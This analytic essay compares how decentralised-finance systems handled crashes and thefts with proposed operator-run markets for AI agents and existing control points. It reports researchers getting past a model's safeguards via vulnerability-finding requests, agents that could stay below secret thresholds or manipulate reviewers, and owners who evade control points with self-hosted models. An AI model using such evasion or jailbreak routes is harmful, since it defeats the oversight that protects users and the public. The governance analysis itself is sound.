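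He had a point, since nobody had to approve the sales or find money for a rescue. But Aave faced an easier test than the futures exchanges. Its sales were about 1% of the total, its borrowers had posted more than they owed, and it didn't accept most of the small tokens that fell furthest. It had also handled larger sales in August 2024 and February 2025.

Its price reports were the weak point. Some arrived five blocks, or about a minute, late, and the reported price of one token, LINK, differed by 32% from its price on the blockchain. A borrower complained that the contract had taken nearly 17,000 LINK to repay a debt of $157,266. After the 7% bonus for whoever carries out the sale, that implied a price of about $9.92 per LINK, which the borrower thought was too low. Another user posted a screenshot of LINK trading at $7.90 on Binance, so the contract's price may well have been right. But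 when the borrower asked about a refund, a fellow user replied that nothing could be done, whereas Binance's customers could at least complain to a company.

USDe caused Aave little trouble because Aave's risk managers had fixed the token's price to that of USDT, another stablecoin. This protected borrowers from the temporary collapse in USDe's price on Binance. If USDe's reserves had failed, however, Aave would have kept lending against a nearly worthless token, and depositors would have borne the loss. No setting is safe in both cases. Someone had to judge in advance which mistake was more likely, and the contract then applied that judgement automatically.

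A price error can also cause forced sales when the market is calm. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a faulty setting made Aave value one form of ether 2.85% too low, which triggered about $26 million of liquidations. Such a small error matters when borrowers are close to the limit. If a contract allows a debt of up to 95% of the collateral, someone who owes $93 against $100 of collateral is safe. If the same error values that collateral at $97.15, the debt becomes 95.7% of it and the contract sells the collateral.

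### Rescues and freezes

These contracts handled falling prices better than theft. If an attacker finds a flaw, the code still pays out as written, and any remedy has to come from people.

Wormhole is a bridge between blockchains, which locks up a token on one blockchain and issues a matching one on another. In February 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in it to issue 120,000 tokens, worth over $320 million, without any ether behind them. The next day Jump Crypto, a trading firm that owned Wormhole's developer, put in 120,000 ether of its own. No rule required this, but Jump's investment would have been worth little if the bridge had failed.

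In May 2025 an attacker used an arithmetic flaw to take about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the operators whose computers confirm transactions, refused to process transactions from the attacker's addresses. That trapped about $162 million, but the attacker had already moved some $60 million to Ethereum. Validators with about 90% of the voting power voted for a change to Sui's software that moved the trapped money without the attacker's signature. Cetus covered the rest with its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation.

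The largest test of this kind in decentralised finance in 2026 began in April, when an attacker took about $292 million of the token rsETH from a bridge used by Kelp DAO. The attack left Aave with up to $230 million in bad debt, according to The Defiant. That was several hundred times its loss in October. Extra collateral protects a lender from an ordinary fall in price, but it gives much less protection when the collateral token loses its backing.

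Some of the stolen money had reached Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 elected members, and nine of them acting together can change its core contracts immediately. The council temporarily rewrote one contract so that it could send a transaction as if it came from the thief, moved 30,766 ether (about $71 million) out of the thief's reach, and restored the original code. The council described these steps on Arbitrum's forum in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

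Other firms and projects formed a group called DeFi United and raised over $303 million to cover the losses, according to BestInfoCrypto (2026). Arbitrum's token holders voted to give the group the frozen ether, with 90.96% in favour. But by then a lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, had posted a court-authorised restraining notice on the same forum. His clients had won damages against North Korea, which investigators blamed for the theft, and they wanted the ether as payment. The court later let the ether move to Aave while the dispute continued. ForkLog reported that court documents classed Arbitrum's DAO as a general partnership. Partners can be personally liable for a general partnership's debts, so anyone who votes in the DAO has reason to worry.

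The council acted again on 30 October, a day after hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance. It froze 8,426 ether and nearly 75 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. By early December, a vote to return them to Binance had reached the minimum turnout, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Binance has promised to cover the council members' legal costs without limit, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*.

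Far more of the stolen money was in USDC. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* lists five frozen wallets linked to Circle that held about $825 million. Circle is an ordinary company with an address, so a court can send it an order.

### Is decentralisation an illusion?

Aramonte and his co-authors predicted in 2021 that people would have to step in like this. Their argument extends the idea of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every event, so companies give managers the authority to deal with surprises. Code can't cover every event either, a problem the economists call "algorithm incompleteness". Someone must therefore make the decisions the code doesn't cover, and in practice that power belongs to the holders of voting tokens, who are often the developers. Blockchains also tend to concentrate power in large validators, because running costs are mostly fixed and validators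 who commit more coins earn more.

One of their own examples shows the problem with having nobody in charge. In October 2021, an update to Compound, another lending system, began handing out $90 million in rewards by mistake. Its founder said nobody had a control to switch the payments off.

Defenders reply that an emergency power isn't the same as a central operator, because the contracts normally run without Arbitrum's council. The council needed nine members to agree, disclosed what it did, and left the final decision about the money to a public vote. One supporter wrote on the forum that its powers had never been a secret. Chitra makes a related case for hybrid systems, arguing that Hyperliquid's emergency responses to market manipulation would have been nearly impossible in a fully decentralised system.

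The economists wrote that every platform has a central governance framework, but some systems come closer to full decentralisation than that suggests. Liquity, a lending system that opened in 2021, has loan contracts that nobody can change. The drawback became clear in early 2025, when its developers found a flaw in a new version and couldn't repair it. They advised users to withdraw their money and released a corrected version months later.

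So full decentralisation is possible, but users often don't want it once something has gone wrong. A small group can act in time, though everyone else then has to trust it. Several forum users who praised Arbitrum's freeze also asked when the council may use its power, who may request it, and what would prevent abuse. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, for any purpose. He contrasted it with Aave, whose voters couldn't change its settings fast enough during the same crisis.

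### What AI agents could use

AI agents can already use these contracts, and Gong expects decentralised finance to be the first testing ground for payments between agents.

Excess collateral would solve a problem that Moltbook couldn't, which is that one owner can create many false identities. If a data seller gives any agent $100 of credit for every $150 the agent locks in a contract, an owner with 1,000 false identities gains nothing from them, because each one has to lock up its own $150. The seller doesn't need to know who anyone is. But this only helps owners who already have the money. A small firm that wants its agent to buy now and pay next month out of its earnings can't get credit this way. Decentralised lenders can't offer ordinary mortgages for the same reason.

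A contract can also hold a payment in escrow and release it when a condition on the blockchain is met. If the condition concerns anything outside the blockchain, the contract needs an oracle to report whether it has been met. Market prices are among the easiest facts for an oracle to report because many exchanges publish them, yet late or mistaken prices still caused trouble in 2020, 2025 and 2026. It would be harder for an oracle to report whether a hotel room booked by an agent was available on the night, since perhaps only the hotel and the guest would know.

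The contract could collect answers from several reporters and accept the majority's. With seven reporters who have each deposited $10,000, a cheat has to win over four, who together risk $40,000. That may be enough to protect a payment of $5,000, but not one of $100,000. This protection also assumes that someone will discover the lie and take the liars' deposits. If the contract counts the majority's answer as true, the four liars keep their deposits and the three honest reporters may lose theirs.

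A contract also cannot judge the quality of an agent's work, so the buyer would still need a human or AI judge, as with forfeitable bonds.

Finally, a contract can't spend money that nobody has put into it. Aramonte and his co-authors noted that decentralised finance relies entirely on private collateral and has no equivalent of a bank that can expand its lending in a crisis. Maker raised more money by selling new tokens, but only because buyers expected it to survive. In May 2022 the stablecoin system Terra similarly issued trillions of new tokens while confidence was collapsing, and they soon became almost worthless.

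Automatic deleveraging wouldn't help with most harm that agents do, because it requires that somebody gained what somebody else lost. If a stranger's agent deletes a shop's customer records, no one holds a matching profit that a contract could take. Jump Crypto and DeFi United's backers paid for losses because they had a stake in what they were saving, but the shop may have no such backers.

The freezes don't transfer easily to AI agents either. Arbitrum's council could move the stolen ether back because it existed only as an entry in records that the council could change, but the council could not have recalled an e-mail or a copied database.

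## Proposed markets for AI agents: safeguards rebuilt with a centre

After thefts in decentralised finance, many users wanted someone in charge. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a market for AI agents that has an operator from the start. The operator could identify, tax, halt and expel agents, much as an exchange and its regulator can with traders. These powers would cover only agents that trade inside the market, so the proposal depends on keeping agents inside.

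### A partly sealed market

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, ask how permeable an agent market should be, meaning how easily events inside it can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They expect that, without deliberate design, companies deploying agents one by one will create a vast, highly permeable agent economy. A flash crash among agents could then spread directly to people's savings and businesses.

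One barrier they suggest is a separate currency for agents. If a fault let one agent collect a million tokens overnight by fraud, its owner would have to exchange them for dollars before spending them, and the operator could refuse the exchange. If the agent had collected dollars instead, the owner could spend them before anyone noticed.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, sets out the market's rules in more detail. It starts from the speculative premise that AI able to do any task people routinely do might first appear as a network of specialised agents. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Testing each agent separately would miss abilities that only the group has. But most of the proposed rules would be useful even if this never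 happens, because fraud and runaway requests don't require general intelligence.

### One agent, from entry to expulsion

Suppose a small company wants to sell the services of an agent that analyses sales data. Under these rules, the company first proves its legal identity, and a central directory links its name to the agent's cryptographic key. The agent has to pass tests showing that it resists manipulation and that an authorised person can stop it. The company registers it as a "data analyst", which determines the tools and databases it may use. Before the agent takes on high-stakes work, it must also deposit a stake of, say, $2,000.

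A shop's agent then hires it for $300 to study customer records. A smart contract holds the $300 and lists the conditions, including a ban on copying the records elsewhere. The hired agent gets outside data only through approved gateways, and a tamper-proof log records its actions. When it delivers the analysis, an AI judge checks that it met the conditions, and the contract pays.

On a later job, the agent creates dozens of helper agents and sends thousands of requests a minute. The directory links the helpers to the company too, since whoever owns an agent also owns the agents it creates. Automatic controls raise the agent's fees or limit its requests. If the surge continues, they can quarantine the agent or, in an extreme case, pause all non-essential activity in the market. The operator keeps the exact thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

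*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of review for such cases. AI overseers flag the problem, automated adjudicators freeze accounts and gather evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. If they find that the agent copied customer records, the operator revokes its credentials, and the $2,000 goes to the shop or an insurance pool. Because the directory names the company behind the agent, the operator could also turn away that company's next agent. Moltbook had no reliable way to do this.

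Private agreements could achieve part of this, but several steps need an operator whom everyone must obey.

| Step | What participants could arrange themselves | What needs an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Hire an independent auditor | Keeping out agents that nobody has tested |
| Identity | Accept credentials from issuers they trust | One directory that links all of an owner's agents |
| Stakes | Deposit money and agree on a judge | Imposing a judge on an owner who objects |
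| Taxes | Charge for their own services | Collecting from everyone |
| Halts | Stop their own agents | Stopping everyone's at once |
| Expulsion | Refuse to deal with an agent | Making all the others refuse too |

The two papers differ on how centralised the market needs to be. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests decentralised identifiers, which need no registrar. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published three months later, requires registration in a central directory for entry. An operator that wants to expel owners as well as agents needs something like that directory.

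### Charging for each message

In the 1970s the economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency trades to discourage rapid speculation. Tomašev and colleagues adapt the idea to agents, which can send messages at almost no cost and may therefore flood one another with offers or probe a system for weaknesses.

At a tax of a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that exchanges 40 messages to book a hotel would pay 4 cents, while one that sends a server 100 requests a second would pay $8,640 a day. But the tax, like a limit on tool calls, is based on how active an agent is rather than how much harm it does.

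The researchers also propose fees that reflect harm more closely. An agent adding text to a shared database, for example, would pay more if the text mostly repeated what was already there, because clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. But each kind of harm would need its own formula, and repetition is sometimes useful.

Traders can easily escape a tax tied to one market, as they did in Sweden. In 1984 Sweden began taxing share trades made through Swedish brokers, and in 1986 it doubled the rate to 2% for a purchase and sale together. The economist Steven Umlauf found that 60% of trading in the eleven most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. Britain's stamp duty on shares, now usually 0.5%, has lasted because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the trade takes place, and a buyer generally has to pay it to become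 the registered owner. A tax on agents would be harder to avoid if it applied to something they can't easily do without, such as a payment or a call to an AI model.

### What the safeguards cost

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market "would be useless", because agents are valuable for what they do outside it. Every channel that lets an agent book a flight or change a company's records can also let it cause damage. They propose monitoring each channel and having people approve the actions that matter most.

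If 10,000 agents each need human approval for 20 actions a day, and each approval takes 30 seconds, the market needs more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The researchers themselves doubt that human checks could keep up with large volumes, and warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They recommend starting with small pilots, such as a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. These would be good tests of the technology, but they have far fewer connections to the outside world than a personal assistant needs to shop, book travel and answer e-mail.

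Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive. Suppose an agent does a job for $1, and better checks would add 15 cents. It causes a $50 loss in one job in 100 without the checks, and in one job in 500 with them, so the checks prevent an average loss of 40 cents per job. A customer who bears the whole loss should be willing to pay the extra 15 cents, but only if they can tell which agents have the checks. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates for this purpose, and hope that certified agents will sell for higher prices.

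But if three-quarters of the loss falls on strangers, the checks save the customer only 10 cents, and the cheaper agent wins even when everyone can see the certificates. A tax equal to the expected harm to strangers would restore the safer agent's advantage, but the operator would have to estimate that harm beforehand, which the researchers admit is not always possible.

### Dealing outside the market

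Two companies that dislike the market's fees could connect their agents directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats permeability as a collective-action problem, because it results from everyone's choices and no single participant can change it. The researchers hope that better records and safer transactions will attract agents to the market. They also raise the possibility of banning deals with unregistered agents, and call for international agreements so that no country becomes a haven for them.

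Financial activity has often moved to firms outside the rules. In the 1970s, regulation kept US banks from paying much more than 5% on ordinary savings accounts, even when market rates were much higher. Money market funds, which were not banks, could pay savers the market rate, and they grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982. Firms that do much of what banks do under lighter rules are called shadow banks.

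Money market funds had no deposit insurance. In September 2008 one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt, and investors rushed to withdraw from other funds. The US Treasury then offered to guarantee the funds, so savers outside the banking system received protection that the funds had never paid for. The operator of an agent market could face similar pressure to help if deals made outside the market failed and harmed companies that also traded inside it.

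A ban on deals outside the market would be hard to enforce, because two programs can exchange data on private servers without anyone else knowing. Making those deals more expensive might work better. After 2008, regulators moved many derivatives into clearinghouses partly by requiring more collateral for trades that stayed out of them. For agents, insurers could charge more to cover unregistered deals, or the law could make owners prove that they had taken reasonable care. Neither would deter an owner who has no insurance and can't be found.

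### Who controls the operator?

An operator that can freeze anyone's money and expel anyone's agent is dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the market's controls and disable them or use them against others. They recommend several independent overseers, and licensed auditors and insurers that compete to certify agents. But they say only that keeping the central operator honest will take "robust socio-technical solutions", and this is the least developed part of the design.

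In the early 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police its dealers, who had gained too much influence over it. The association moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and strengthened its oversight.

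An AI company that ran an agent market while its own agents traded there would have a similar conflict of interest. The SEC had the legal power to investigate Nasdaq's dealers. An agent market would need a regulator with equivalent power, and if the market operated worldwide, governments would have to agree on who that should be.

### Control points that already exist

Agents may not need a new operator, because most of them already depend on a few large companies.

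| Company | What it can do | How an agent's owner might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse to serve a customer's agents | Switch models, or download one |
| Cloud company | Shut down the computers an agent runs on | Move to another host or a private computer |
| Payment network | Block a card or payment token | Use cryptocurrency, or do things that cost nothing |
| Tool registry, a public list of tools for agents | Remove a dangerous tool | Connect to the tool directly |

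Each company sees only part of what an agent does. A cloud company may know who rents a computer but not what the agent running on it does, while a model provider can read the agent's requests but may not know whether a payment went through. The companies would have to combine their records to trace an agent from its instructions to the damage it caused.

Companies like these have cut off a customer before. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, Amazon stopped hosting its website, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it, all without a court order. WikiLeaks found other hosts within days. Losing payments did more damage, and WikiLeaks later claimed this had cut its revenue by 95%. Control points can therefore be powerful without a formal operator, but the people cut off may have nowhere to appeal. Control points would also have less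 effect on an agent that needs no money.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used a model provider as a control point. On 12 June, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government placed export controls on it and on a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

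The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's reply that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

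An agent that could use only Fable 5 would have stopped working on 12 June, wherever its owner lived. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so owners could switch to one of them or to a competitor's model. But a company that had tested its invoice agent on Fable 5 would have had to retest it after switching, because instructions that work with one model may fail with another. The newest competing model, GPT-5.6, might not have been available, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners.

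Access also returned unevenly. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access, including for partners abroad. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait beyond 1 July. Anthropic also began using Opus 4.8 to handle requests that the new filter blocked, so an agent could start a job on one model and have a weaker one handle some of the steps.

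As an emergency brake, the order was fast and reached users worldwide through one company, but it was crude. Though aimed at foreign nationals, it also cut off Americans, and it removed the model from every customer rather than just those misusing it. An exchange publishes the price fall that will trigger a halt, so traders can prepare. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* objects that the US has no set process for approving advanced models. Without one, a company can't know what would make its agents' model unavailable, or for how long.

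### Agents on downloaded models

Anthropic's list of models that could find the same vulnerabilities also included Kimi K2.7. It belongs to a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. An agent running on a private copy would have kept working on 12 June. An order to Moonshot could not have recalled the copies people already had.

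Self-hosting has limits. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many owners rent machines from a cloud company, which can shut those machines down. A smaller model can run on a laptop, where no provider or cloud company can stop it, but websites can still turn the agent away if they recognise it as an agent.

The existing control points therefore work best against commercial agents with paying, identifiable owners. These agents may well be the majority, and they can do serious damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The controls work least well against someone who has planned to avoid them, and more owners will be able to do so as smaller downloadable models become more capable.

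### Rules for the willing

Organisations that want safer dealings can agree on shared rules without waiting for a universal operator, as in the federated tier that Reid and colleagues describe. Card companies did this with a common security standard for businesses that handle card numbers. They impose it through contracts with banks, which pass the duty on to merchants. A merchant that ignores it can face penalties and eventually lose the ability to take cards. The standard works without covering every shop in the world because merchants value accepting cards enough to comply.

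A group of hospitals and suppliers could similarly refuse orders from any agent whose owner hadn't joined their scheme. Members would agree on tests and deposits, and give one person authority to halt all their agents. Suppliers would have reason to join if the hospitals bought enough. The scheme would be weaker for an open website that wants business from strangers, and failures at firms outside it could still hurt members, as happened to New York's banks in 1907.

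### Laws that follow the company

Governments can also regulate the companies that make or use agents, whichever markets those agents trade in. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act does this by placing duties on the providers of models and AI systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The Act can apply to a foreign company if its system's output is used in the EU.

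But the Act's strictest rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and that classification depends largely on a system's intended use. A company might buy a general office agent to arrange meetings and later use it to screen job applicants. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough.

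The Act also leaves gaps in supervision. Providers of high-risk systems must build in ways for people to oversee and stop them. Deployers must assign competent people to watch the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to carry out all of the provider's oversight measures. Companies that make only the tools an agent uses largely fall outside the Act, even though those tools may let the agent move money or delete files. People who run an agent for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, which leaves out many hobbyists who host their own agents.

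Regulators can enforce the Act through existing control points, and in some circumstances can ask other companies to cut off the interface through which customers reach a dangerous system. This resembles the Fable 5 suspension, but with a legal framework that sets out who may act and why. The regulators may lack the staff to use this power well. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, while METR had about 30 working mainly on the risks of advanced agents. The rules for high-risk systems have also been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

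California and New York have chosen a simpler trigger. Their laws on advanced AI apply to large developers, so regulators don't have to predict how customers will use each agent. But small companies can also build or deploy dangerous agents.

Courts may fill some of the gaps. Hammond and colleagues worried that nobody would be liable for harm that a developer or user could not reasonably have expected. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have changed what companies should expect. A deployer that has read about agents exceeding their instructions can no longer easily claim that such behaviour was a surprise. That gives companies a reason to install spending caps and approval steps before an accident, even if no market operator requires them. Liability helps a victim only if the victim can find the deployer and the deployer can pay.

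### What companies had built by late 2026

Developers have made more progress on connecting agents than on governing them. Google introduced Agent2Agent, an open protocol, in 2025. An agent using it publishes a card listing its skills and how to reach it, so that other agents can send it work. The card can name the organisation that provides the agent, but the protocol doesn't establish the agent's legal owner, hold a deposit or give anyone the power to halt every agent that uses it. Tomašev and colleagues warned that if such standards make connecting agents easy enough, the agent economy could grow faster than its safeguards.

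Other parts of the proposed market exist separately. Mastercard and Visa can recognise and limit agents' card payments, and smart contracts can hold stakes. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched an open platform meant to secure agents from testing to deployment. Tools like these help a company control its own agents, but not those of other companies.
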